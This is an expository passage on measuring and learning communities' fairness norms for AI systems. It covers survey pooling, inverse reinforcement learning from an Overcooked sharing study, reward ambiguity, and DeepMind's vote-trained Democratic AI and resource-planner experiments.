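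The bonus gives people a reason to predict others' answers carefully and honestly, but they can all be wrong about each other. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home and underestimated how many other men did. A researcher who paid such men to match the most common answer might well record a norm that few of them supported. The method also pays minorities to report the majority's view. If three of the ten villagers belong to a family with its own customs, they earn more by predicting what the other seven will say. Asking people separately for their own opinions reveals both problems, but someone then has to decide whether to use those opinions or the reported norm.

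### Partial pooling

All these methods give unreliable results when only a few people take part. Suppose five villagers say on average that 65 percent of the fund should go out by need, while the average across all the villages in the region is 45 percent. The programmers could trust the five villagers, who may be unusual, or use the regional figure, which ignores the village. Partial pooling blends the two according to how much evidence there is:

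$$\hat{\theta}_j = w_j\bar{y}_j + (1 - w_j)\mu, \qquad w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_j}$$

Here $\bar{y}_j$ is the average answer in village $j$, $\mu$ is the average across all villages, and $n_j$ is the number of people who answered in village $j$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much people within a village differ, and $\tau$ measures how much villages truly differ from one another. The weight $w_j$ approaches 1 as more villagers answer. It also rises when villages differ a lot, because the overall average is then a less accurate estimate for any one village.

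If $\sigma$ is 25 percentage points and $\tau$ is 10, then $\tau^2$ is 100 and $\sigma^2$ is 625. With five villagers, the weight is 100 / (100 + 125), or 0.44, and the estimate is 0.44 × 65 + 0.56 × 45, or about 54 percent.

| Villagers who answered | Weight on the village | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 54% |
| 25 | 0.80 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.94 | 64% |

Across many villages, blending makes the estimates more accurate. With five answers per village, the typical error falls from about 11 percentage points to about 7. Villages that really are unusual don't benefit. If the true figure for this village is 65 percent, the blended estimate will typically miss by about 12 points, slightly more than the villagers' own average would. The method therefore helps most communities but gives a small one with distinctive norms a less accurate estimate until more of its members answer.

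Partial pooling also doesn't fix a bad question. If the item has a different intercept in this village, more answers only make the programmers more confident in the wrong number. And if researchers built the overall average mostly from WEIRD samples, partial pooling will pull the estimate for every village with little data towards a WEIRD answer.

### How much a country's average reveals

Programmers with no data from a village might use its country's average instead, and the Global Preferences Survey gives a good idea of how much that would help. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the survey. In 2012, Gallup surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries with roughly 90 percent of the world's population between them. The questions covered patience, risk-taking, trust, altruism, positive reciprocity (returning favours) and negative reciprocity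 (punishing unfair treatment). For altruism, for example, people said how willing they were to give to good causes and how much of an unexpected windfall they would donate.

Falk and colleagues chose the questions that best predicted German students' choices in experiments with real money. The same questions might not have been the best predictors in other countries.

Average preferences differed considerably between countries, but people within each country differed much more:

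| Preference | Share of variation between countries | Share within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | 93.0% |

For altruism, knowing someone's country reduces the typical error in guessing their score by only about 6 percent. If two countries' averages differ by one standard deviation of all the national averages, a random person from the higher-scoring country will outscore a random person from the other about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

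Some of the variation within countries is noise, because people answer carelessly or would answer differently next week. But even if half of it were noise, countries would account for only about 22 percent of the remaining variation in altruism. Similarly, Taras and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries.

A national average can be very precise and still be a poor guide to a particular village. With 1,000 respondents, partial pooling would give a country's own average for altruism a weight above 0.99, so there is almost no doubt about what the average is. The survey can't show how well that average describes the village, because its figures don't separate differences between villages from differences between neighbours. If most of the variation is between neighbours, villages in the same country will have similar averages, and the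 national figure will be a reasonable guess for a village as a whole, even though it fits few of the people in it. If villages differ as much as those of the Pahari Korwa did in the public goods game, the national figure will be a bad guess for many villages too.

The programmers could still start from the national figure, pooling towards it instead of a global average, and give more weight to the villagers' own answers as they come in. For altruism, if villages within a country varied as much as countries do, answers from 20 villagers would carry about 77 percent of the weight.

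## Learning a community's standard from its behaviour

Programmers who don't trust questionnaires could instead watch how people share things and have a computer work out the standard behind their behaviour. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the rewards, such as a point for winning at chess, and a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the inverse method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, although economists were already using similar mathematics to infer people's preferences in the 1980s.

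Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested whether a program could pick up a cultural difference in generosity this way.

### A kitchen with a bridge

The study used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks work on opposite sides of a kitchen, and each tries to deliver as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions and earns its cook 10 points. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further for them. The left cook can help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two sides, but this takes time away from making soup.

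The players were 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Oliveira and colleagues expected the Latino players to share more, because earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist. Everyone played the first round on the easier side. The players didn't know that the other cook was a bot. The bot called for help whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed.

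White players shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup they delivered, or about one for every seven soups, while Latino players shared 0.24, or about one for every four. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But sharing also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.28, both more than twice the difference between the group averages.

The measure can also make a slow cook look generous. Someone who gives away one onion scores 0.25 if they deliver four soups but 0.5 if they deliver only two.

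### From moves to rewards

For training data, the researchers cut the first round into short sequences, each running from the moment a player picked up an onion to the moment she put it down. Of the 2,958 sequences, 476 ended at the bridge and the rest at the player's own pot. The algorithm then ran separately on the Latino and the White sequences:

1. It describes each moment of the game with 18 numbers, called features. Some give the cook's position relative to the onions, the stove and the bridge. Others answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the other cook has an onion.
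2. A small neural network turns the 18 numbers into one number, the reward. Its settings are arbitrary at first.
3. A simulated cook learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible. A policy is a rule for choosing the next move.
4. The computer works out how often the simulated cook would be in each state of the game and compares this with how often the human players were.
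5. It adjusts the network to raise the reward for states that people visited more than the simulated cook did, and to lower it for states they visited less. Then it goes back to step 3.

The signal for the adjustment in step 5 is a simple subtraction:

$$\text{signal}(s) = \mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu_n(s)]$$

Here $\mu_D(s)$ is how often people were in state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}[\mu_n(s)]$ is how often the simulated cook is expected to be there in round $n$ of training. Suppose an onion is on the bridge in 4 percent of the human moves but only 1 percent of the simulated ones. The signal is then +3 percentage points, and the network raises the reward for having an onion there. Once the two frequencies match, the signal is zero and no correction is needed.

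To compare the finished networks, Oliveira and colleagues defined a sharing ratio. They took a route that ends at the bridge and a route that ends at the cook's own pot, rescaled the rewards along each, and averaged them over the steps:

$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{average reward on the sharing route}}{\text{average reward on the cooking route}}$$

If the averages were 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the ratio would be 0.5. The network that learned from Latino players had a higher ratio than the one that learned from White players. Both ratios fell between those of two comparison networks, one for a cook who shares every onion and one for a cook who shares none. Even the network for the cook who never shares had a ratio above zero, because both routes include actions the network rewards, such as carrying an onion.

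### New kitchens and a different task

The researchers moved the cook, the onions and the counters to make six new layouts, where a program that only copied people's moves would be little use. They applied the same reward networks without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the layouts, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino network had the higher sharing ratio in all six, which suggests that the learned rewards don't depend on the exact floor plan. The same two networks produced every result, so the six layouts don't count as six separate confirmations of a cultural difference.

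The researchers then moved from the kitchen to a task about donating money. One agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer agent starts with 2, and both have to pay expenses at each of 100 steps. The first agent's income roughly covers its expenses on average, while the poorer agent's falls far short. At each step, the first agent either keeps its money or donates one unit. It gets a reward of 1 for having money and a penalty of 1 for running out. When the poorer agent has money, the first agent also gets a reward of 0.27 in the Latino version and 0.08 in the White version. The Latino version donated more often.

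The two figures come from the kitchen, but the researchers, not the program, linked giving away onions to giving away money. They relabelled "other agent has onion" as "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as "I have the resource". With those labels, an agent that gets a reward of 0.27 when the other agent has the resource will naturally donate more than one that gets 0.08.

No human players did the donation task, so nobody knows whether the Latino players would have given more money than the White players. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the AI would be culturally misaligned if people's donations did not match the agents'. They cite Cronk's trust game, in which the Maasai may have played differently because of one sentence about *osotua*.

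Rajesh Rao, the senior researcher, suggests in a University of Washington news release that a company could use this approach to fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. He expects the method to scale with more data. That may be right, but the experiment covered only two groups in one country and one kind of generosity. Players received a flat two dollars however many soups they delivered, so they gave up points but no money by helping. Oliveira and colleagues say the gap between the groups might change if soups earned cash.

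Women made up 77.9 percent of the White players and 51.8 percent of the Latino players, and men shared more than women. The gender effect was about twice the size of the cultural one. Latino players still shared significantly more after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics, so gender doesn't explain the whole difference, but a rough calculation suggests that it could explain between a quarter and a half of the raw gap. Because the networks learned from the raw data, some of what the "Latino" network learned may be how men play.

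### A standard that moves within minutes

In the second round, players switched to the harder side of the kitchen. Half of them, chosen at random, got a bot that put onions on the bridge for them, and the other half got a bot that never shared. Everyone then returned to the easier side for a third round. Players who had received help shared about twice as much as in the first round, while the others shared about as much as before. By then the difference between Latino and White players was no longer statistically significant.

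The 300 players shared an average of about 0.18 onions per soup in the first round, so doubling that adds another 0.18, which is more than the original gap of 0.10 between the groups. A minute with a helpful partner apparently mattered more than cultural background. The networks learned only from the first round, and third-round data would probably have given them a different standard.

Perhaps the players had one standard all along, such as "help people if others have helped you". The network couldn't have learned this rule, because none of its 18 features records what happened in an earlier round. A program that managed the village fund would also influence the behaviour it was learning from. If it gave out little money at first, the villagers might share less with each other, and it would infer that they didn't value sharing much.

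### Several rewards for one behaviour

Before the program took over, the village fund paid 100, 200, 300 and 600 coins to households of one, two, three and six people. A program that studied those payouts could infer that the villagers want equal pay per person. If everyone in the village works, however, the payouts fit equal pay per worker just as well. The two rules would produce different payouts only when a baby was born or somebody grew too old to work.

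The same thing can happen in the kitchen. Suppose one reward function gives a cook a point when her neighbour picks up an onion from the bridge, and another gives her the point as soon as she puts it there. If the neighbour always takes the onion, the two add up to the same total whatever she does, and she will behave identically under both. Leaving aside any preference for earlier rewards, they are related by

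$$r_{\text{put}} = r_{\text{pick up}} + \Phi(\text{after}) - \Phi(\text{before})$$

where $\Phi$ is 1 while an onion is on the bridge and 0 otherwise. Putting the onion down adds a point and picking it up takes one away, so the extra terms cancel. Mathematicians call a quantity like $\Phi$ a potential. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result, which is that behaviour alone identifies a reward function only up to a potential of this kind. The ambiguity is harmless until the kitchen changes. If a new shelf blocked the neighbour's way, a cook with the first reward function would stop sharing, while a cook with the second would go on leaving onions where nobody could reach them.

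Some reward functions fit the observed behaviour without explaining it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives the example of a constant reward, under which any behaviour is optimal. One remedy is to choose the reward function under which the people observed do much better than some policy known to be bad. That narrows the choice, but somebody has to supply the bad policy, and in a study of fairness, doing so may already decide much of what counts as fair.

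A better remedy is to watch people in more than one setting. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on proofs that as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Its algorithm first samples every available environment, then repeatedly chooses the one where another demonstration would be most informative. In tests, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. Oliveira and colleagues had six more kitchens available and could have asked people to play in some of them. In the village, the programmers could look for years when the number of workers differed from the number of people to feed.

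The guarantee holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of features that the programmers already know and the people are close to optimal at getting what they want. The error grows the further they fall short of optimal.

### Telling values from mistakes

Suppose a player hears the call for help and cooks her own soup. She may care more about soup than about her neighbour, or she may have meant to help and missed the signal in the rush. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which is what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns what she wants into what she does. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and many pairs produce the same one:

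- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she plans well.
- She wants the opposite, and she always picks the worst option for herself.
- She wants nothing in particular, and acts as she does regardless.

Since all three descriptions predict the same behaviour, watching her in more kitchens doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several fit the evidence, doesn't work here either. The absurd pairs are among the simplest available, and reversing both the values and the planning in any sensible pair gives another that is about equally simple.

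They still think the task may be possible. People constantly judge what others want and where they have slipped up, and these judgments often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose building them into the software. The kitchen algorithm already contains one, because it belongs to a family of methods that treat errors as random and assume that people choose better options more often. If players regularly missed the call for help, such a method would tend to attribute this to a lack of interest in helping.

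A program used in different societies also needs its assumptions calibrated to each one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work suggesting that basic intuitions about rationality vary between cultures. Programmers who decide what counts as a mistake may be applying their own culture's idea of good sense to other societies. Someone from Boston might well code refusing a generous offer as an error, although the Au and the Gnau regularly refuse such offers.

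The method can work very well where people agree on what a mistake is. Driving is an example, since most drivers want to arrive soon and safely, and nearly everyone recognises a wrong turn. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the method's largest published real-world use, in which Google inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

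Economists agree much less about public goods games, and still dispute how far players contribute out of concern for others and how far because they misunderstand the rules. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied a version of the method to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people. They first grouped players whose contributions rose and fell in similar patterns, even if in different rounds. They then fitted a model in which each player can switch between intending to cooperate and intending to defect. They classed 21.4 percent of the players as "Switchers", who change intentions often.

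Earlier studies had put between 18.5 and 32 percent of players into leftover categories such as "confused" or "others". Hausladen and colleagues interpret much of this erratic play as purposeful. They may be right, but a model built from two intentions that players switch between will tend to describe erratic play as switching. Whether players are switching or confused would matter when designing an automated controller. If Switchers often return to cooperation by themselves, as Hausladen and colleagues report, a controller that penalised the first low contribution could turn a brief lapse into a lasting conflict. Confused players would need a clearer explanation of the rules.

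### Poverty and fear

People also fail to do what they want because they lack the means or are afraid to. Pisor and colleagues describe a fishing community on the Pacific coast of Colombia where people short of food gave less food and money to others in daily life. A program that learned from these gifts, without information about hunger, would infer that the hungrier people cared less about sharing. But when a researcher handed out coins and let people divide them among photographs of their neighbours, those short of food were as likely to give as anyone else.

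Fear can hide a preference in a similar way. In another game in the same community, people could pay to reduce somebody else's payout, and they tended to target the wealthy. Poor people may rarely punish rich neighbours openly, so an observer of village life could easily miss their wish to do it. On the Fijian island of Yasawa, where choices in the games were also confidential, players were more punitive than the researchers had expected from fieldwork. A program that learned only from public behaviour might mistake silence about a rich neighbour's conduct for approval.

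Pisor and colleagues advise researchers to decide deliberately which everyday constraints a game should relax. Handing out coins removes poverty for the length of the game, and keeping choices confidential removes much of the fear. The results then show what people would do without those constraints, which may differ from what they will do once the constraints return. For a fund about to give hungry households money, it is arguably more useful to know how they behave once they have some. If the programmers plan for it in advance, they could also record how much food each household has and include it among the features.

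The kitchen game avoided the simplest form of this problem because every player had an endless supply of onions. But time was scarce, and players still struggling with the controls had less of it to spare.

### Learning rules instead of rewards

Some researchers doubt that a reward function is the right thing to look for. People often fall short of their own norms, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they think they should do. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, argue that neither demonstrations nor optimised rewards fully reveal a norm. They recorded 3,456 interactions among 96 people playing a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach a crossing, then compared the successful encounters with the failed ones. In the successful ones, the outcome became predictable early, one player yielded while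 the other went ahead, and the player with the better position usually went first. A program that used these principles scored 43 percent higher with human partners than people did with each other.

Comparing successes with failures gives a program evidence that ordinary demonstrations lack. The comparison requires knowing which encounters succeeded, which Yang and colleagues decided by adding up the two players' scores. This makes sense at a crossing, where nobody wants a collision. But when people divide a fund, those who disagree about fairness will also disagree about which divisions were successes.

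Punishment is also evidence of a community's standard. *NormGym* (2026) simulates a community whose hidden norm a newcomer has to work out. There are 50 possible norms, 11 of them about allocating shared resources. Seeing others comply narrows the possibilities, while a sanction shows directly that the community forbids something. But everyone in *NormGym* is subject to the same norm. Among the students in Muscat and Riyadh, punishment had no clear relationship to how much a person contributed, so a newcomer who learned from it could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

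A program could also express what it learns as explicit rules, an approach that *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. For *osotua*, one rule might be "if your partner is in need and you can help, give". Villagers could read and challenge such a rule more easily than the settings of a neural network. They could also spot a custom that some of them consider unjust, though whether a program should follow it is a separate ethical question.

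Disagreement within a community remains a problem. Oliveira and colleagues learned one reward function per group, although some White players shared more than most Latino players. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead sorts people into clusters with different values and learns a policy for each, though so far only in artificial environments. If seven people in the village wanted equal shares and three wanted help to go to the needy, the clusters would give the program more information than an average would. The program would still have one fund to divide, and the villagers might prefer to vote on how to divide it.

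## An AI system that divides money by popular vote

In an early machine learning experiment, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an automated controller to divide a fund among players in whatever way would win the most votes from them. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and they call the method Democratic AI. Because the controller's measure is the number of votes and its target is as many as possible, the designers never have to write a formula for fairness.

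### The game and three ready-made rules

Groups of four play a public goods game online for ten rounds. In every round one player receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the version. Chance decides who gets the larger income. The common fund grows by 60 percent, and a "referee" divides it. The referee can be a person, a trained program or one of three simple rules:

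- The **strict egalitarian** rule gives everyone an equal share.
- The **libertarian** rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution.
- The **liberal egalitarian** rule pays in proportion to the fraction of their income that players contribute, so 2 coins out of 4 count as much as 5 out of 10.

The liberal egalitarian rule is close to the meritocratic view of fairness, because it rewards what players choose to do and ignores the luck of their starting income. If player $i$ has income $e_i$ and contributes $c_i$, the payout is

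$$y_i = 1.6\,C \times \frac{c_i/e_i}{\sum_j c_j/e_j}$$

where $C$ is the total of all contributions.

Suppose four players have incomes of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and contribute 5, 4, 2 and 0. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6.

| Player | Income | Contributes | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Sami | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
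| Tove | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Udo | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, Udo gives nothing and finishes the round with 8.4 coins, including the coins Udo kept, while Sami gives everything and finishes with 4.4.

The rules also create different incentives. If Ruth contributed a sixth coin, her payout would rise by 0.4 coins under the strict egalitarian rule, 1.6 under the libertarian rule and about 1.09 under the liberal egalitarian rule. If the other three were already contributing everything they had, her payout under the liberal egalitarian rule would rise by only 0.91 coins, so she would lose money by contributing the extra coin.

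In a first experiment with 756 people, behaviour largely followed these incentives. Contributions declined over the ten rounds under equal sharing and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players soon learned to contribute, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat, which left less in the fund for everyone.

### Training on simulated voters

Training the program on live players would have been slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues built simulated ones.

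1. They collected games from about 4,000 people, who played under a variety of rules.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people. Each network stands in for one player and predicts that player's next contribution from what everyone has contributed and received so far.
3. They gave the simulated players votes. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout divided by their income, so the simulated players vote on that basis.
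4. They held a tournament among rules that blend the three ready-made ones. The liberal egalitarian rule won, and it became the opponent for the program to beat.
5. The program, another neural network, received the four players' incomes and contributions in each round and divided the fund. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it 10,000 times to win more simulated votes.
6. They froze the program and tested it on new people.

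For the third step, let $R_A$ be the sum of a player's payouts under referee A, divided by the player's income per round. The probability of a vote for A over B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If Sami receives two more coins in total under A, the difference is 2/4, or 0.5, and he votes for A with a probability of 67 percent. The same two coins are only 0.2 of Ruth's income, so she votes for A with a probability of 57 percent. A program designed to win votes will therefore get more of them by giving a spare coin to a poorer player.

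### What the new voters chose

Each new group played ten rounds with equal shares and then ten rounds under each of two referees, whom the players knew only as A and B. Each player then voted for the referee they wanted in a final paid game. If three of the four chose A, the group had a 75 percent chance of getting A, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Opponent | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
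|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% |
| Program that learned from simulated selfish players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The preprint by Koster and colleagues reports 63.3 percent for the human referees. The referees were 61 former players who practised for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote. They responded less to contributions than the program did, and gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. It would be unfair to conclude from this that people are bad at dividing money, because the referees had practised on three full games, while the program had trained on about five million simulated pairs of games.

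The win over the liberal egalitarian rule is less impressive than it looks. The AI's rule beat it most clearly, with 64.5 percent of the vote, when all four players had the same income, but in that case the liberal egalitarian rule is identical to the libertarian one. In the four versions with unequal incomes, the preprint's vote counts add up to 711 out of 1,396 for the AI's rule, or 50.9 percent, a lead that chance could easily explain. When the incomes were 10, 2, 2 and 2, the AI's rule received only 43.5 percent.

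The rule the program found is similar to the liberal egalitarian one. Both pay players mainly according to the fraction of their income they contribute, but the program's rule returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half. If Tove had contributed one coin instead of two, the liberal egalitarian rule would have paid her about 2.3 coins, and the program's rule would have paid her almost nothing.

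These votes are uncertain evidence of what players consider fair. After voting, players answered questions about the two referees, including which was fairer and which would leave them personally better off. The answer about their own earnings was by far the best predictor of their vote. The spectators in the sixty-country study had nothing to gain, so their choices are better evidence.

The three poorer players could always outvote the richer one, but she could stop contributing. The program that learned from simulated selfish players paid mainly the three poorer players when incomes were unequal. The richer player soon stopped putting money in, which hurt everyone, including the players the program favoured. A minority that pays for the fund therefore has some protection even when it is outvoted. In the village, a household too poor or ill to contribute would have no such protection, and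 the AI's rule would treat it as a free rider.

### What a team elsewhere would have to redo

Koster and colleagues recruited only people in the UK and the United States. Views of fairness vary widely around the world, so a team using the method in Muscat, for example, could keep the code but would have to replace nearly all the data the program learned from.

The team would first need data on local players to imitate. The AI's rule gives low payouts for low contributions, which works if people respond by giving more. In the sixteen-city punishment experiment, free riders responded much less in some cities than in others. The choice of training players also matters, because replacing them with simulated selfish players, and changing nothing else, led to a very different rule when incomes were unequal. Collecting local data is difficult too. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep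 mechanism design*, point out that designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but need people to play under that rule before they can model them well.

The voting formula might not hold in other cultures either. It assumes that people prefer a referee who pays them more relative to their income. A generous referee could lose votes among the Au and the Gnau, who often refuse generous offers.

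The choice of rules is another source of bias. The three ready-made rules come from Western debates about justice, and none of them pays according to need, age or family size. The program could not have discovered such a rule, because it received only incomes and contributions. *HCMD-zero* (Tacchetti and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that doesn't need researchers to supply rival rules. People vote between two versions of a random rule, a program learns from their votes, and new people vote on two versions of the result. After about seven cycles, the program's rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. This method removes one source of bias, but somebody still has to decide what information the program receives. For example, a program for Maasai herders could not learn *osotua* without information about who was in need.

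A vote may also be the wrong way to decide. Some communities leave such matters to elders or talk until everyone can accept the result. Governments that hand out aid face a similar choice between using a formula and letting a community decide. Collecting more votes will not help if a community rejects majority voting. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership.

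### A large community and a small one

Pooling votes from different communities creates another problem. Suppose a town with 900 voters and a fishing hamlet with 100 share a fund. Rule A pays people according to what they contribute, and rule B pays them according to need.

| | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 540 | 360 |
| Hamlet | 5 | 95 |
| Together | 545 | 455 |

Rule A wins with 54.5 percent of the vote, although 95 percent of the hamlet voted against it. If each community had its own fund and its own vote, 635 people would get the rule they wanted instead of 545. If the communities had to share a rule but each counted equally, B would win with an average of 67.5 percent. The voters hold the same opinions in all three cases, so the result depends on who decides how to count their votes.

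A program trained on the pooled votes would keep favouring the town. It would make a change that won over another two percent of the town's voters, a gain of 18 votes, even if the change lost 17 votes in the hamlet. The experiment itself pooled British and American votes, and the team recorded no personal information about the players, so no one can tell from the totals whether British and American players disagreed.

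Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority over a minority, as democracies sometimes do. They consider this less serious in their own game, where the poor outnumber the rich, as they usually do in real life. For other uses, they suggest changing the program's objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. In the example, the designers could require at least 30 percent support in each community, which would rule out A and leave B, which 40 percent of the town chose. That may be a good compromise, but the other 60 percent would disagree, and the votes can't determine whether 30 percent is the right figure.

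Simulated elections can have similar problems. In *LLM Economist* (2025), AI language models play citizens who elect a tax planner by majority every year. The simulation produced majorities that exploited the minority. In one version with 100 citizens, the leader changed almost every year, and each new planner reset the taxes. The voters weren't real, but the result is a reason to test a voting system over many elections before trusting it with a fund.

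Koster and colleagues also deny arguing for "AI government", in which programs make policy without human intervention. They see the method as a way to discover policies that elected representatives would then adopt or reject. Oliver Hauser, one of the team, calls it "only a prototype" in the University of Exeter's *‘Democratic AI’ makes more favoured economic policy decisions*. In the preprint, the team adds that people keep some control by choosing the rival rules. That choice is a real safeguard, but it is also where the designers' own culture is most likely to influence the outcome.

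### Planners that came later

Later programs have mostly had targets other than votes. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes one trained to recommend who should play with whom, rather than to divide money. Groups that used it finished with 77.7 percent cooperation, compared with 42.8 percent in groups with fixed connections.

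Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a fund that can run out. It starts with 200 units, which a planner hands out to four players. They keep what they like and return the rest, which grows by 40 percent. The program's target was the total that players kept over the whole game.

Dividing the fund equally usually emptied it, and only 5 percent of those groups still had all four players active after 40 rounds. Dividing it in proportion to what each player had last returned sustained 60 percent of games, but never with all four players, because someone who returned nothing received nothing and could not recover. The AI planner also cut off players who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It sustained 65 percent of games, more than half of them with all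 four players, and players kept about 150 percent more than under proportional division.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner. It divides a fraction $w$ of the fund equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, with

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

where $R$ is the number of units in the fund. When the fund is 95 percent full, about a third of the money goes out in equal shares. When it is three quarters full, almost none does.

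In a later test, a retrained AI planner earned players more in total than the simple rule did, but players still clearly preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the AI planner's goal. The players again came only from the UK and the United States.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the idea to large networks of overlapping funds. In its simulations, equal sharing drove cooperation almost to zero, while proportional sharing kept it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A trained planner achieved nearly full cooperation and a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. It also led the researchers to a simpler rule that protects people with few connections from falling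 into poverty. But everyone in these simulations changes strategy by the same payoff-based formula, so nobody can refuse to cooperate because a division seems insulting. Tacchetti and colleagues report that researchers in the field do not yet consider their programs ready for real use, especially for redistributing wealth.

### When people adapt to the rule

Suppose villagers left to themselves put 30 percent of their harvest into a common store. A program then begins to pay almost nothing to anyone who gives less than half, and contributions rise to 50 percent. A year later, the programmers retrain it on the latest data. The simulated villagers now contribute half, so the rule seems to fit the village. The programmers may think giving half is a local norm, when they have measured the effect of their own penalty.

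Such retraining is already part of the method. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained their second AI planner on simulated players, which were themselves trained on data from 453 further groups. Many of those groups had already played under the first planner or the simple rule. In another experiment, players under the new planner kept more in the third game than in the first. They evidently learned to do well under it, but they could have done so without coming to think it fair.

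People who live under a rule may also come to agree with it. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs* (Engl, Riedl and Weber, 2017), groups of four played two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds. In one game, players who contributed less than a required minimum lost all their income from that game for the round. Contributions also rose in the other game, which had no such rule, and the increase was 30 to 40 percent as large as in the regulated game. After the rule ended, people who had played under it still contributed more in a single game, even with strangers. They also expected others to contribute more and were more willing to match what others gave.

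If the village responded similarly, the rise of 20 percentage points in the regulated store would bring a rise of 6 to 8 points elsewhere. Villagers might then give about 37 percent to a project that the program didn't control. The programmers would have three candidates for the local standard: 30 percent from before the program, 50 percent under its penalty and 37 percent where the penalty doesn't apply. The program would have influenced the last figure too, though not through direct pressure.

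In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand created something like two cultures in a Harvard laboratory. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. For some people, each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another with the same partner, which made it profitable to build up cooperation. For others, the chance was one in eight, and the reward for exploiting a cooperator was higher. Everyone then played one-off games. People from the cooperative setting gave more, even in the dictator game, and said they trusted people more. In a second experiment, they also punished selfishness more. The experiments were fairly small, with 96 people in six sessions and 122 in ten, but random assignment makes it likely that the rules caused the differences. Some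 of the differences between societies in such games may have arisen in the same way. If so, a program calibrated to how people behave now is partly calibrated to the institutions they happen to have.

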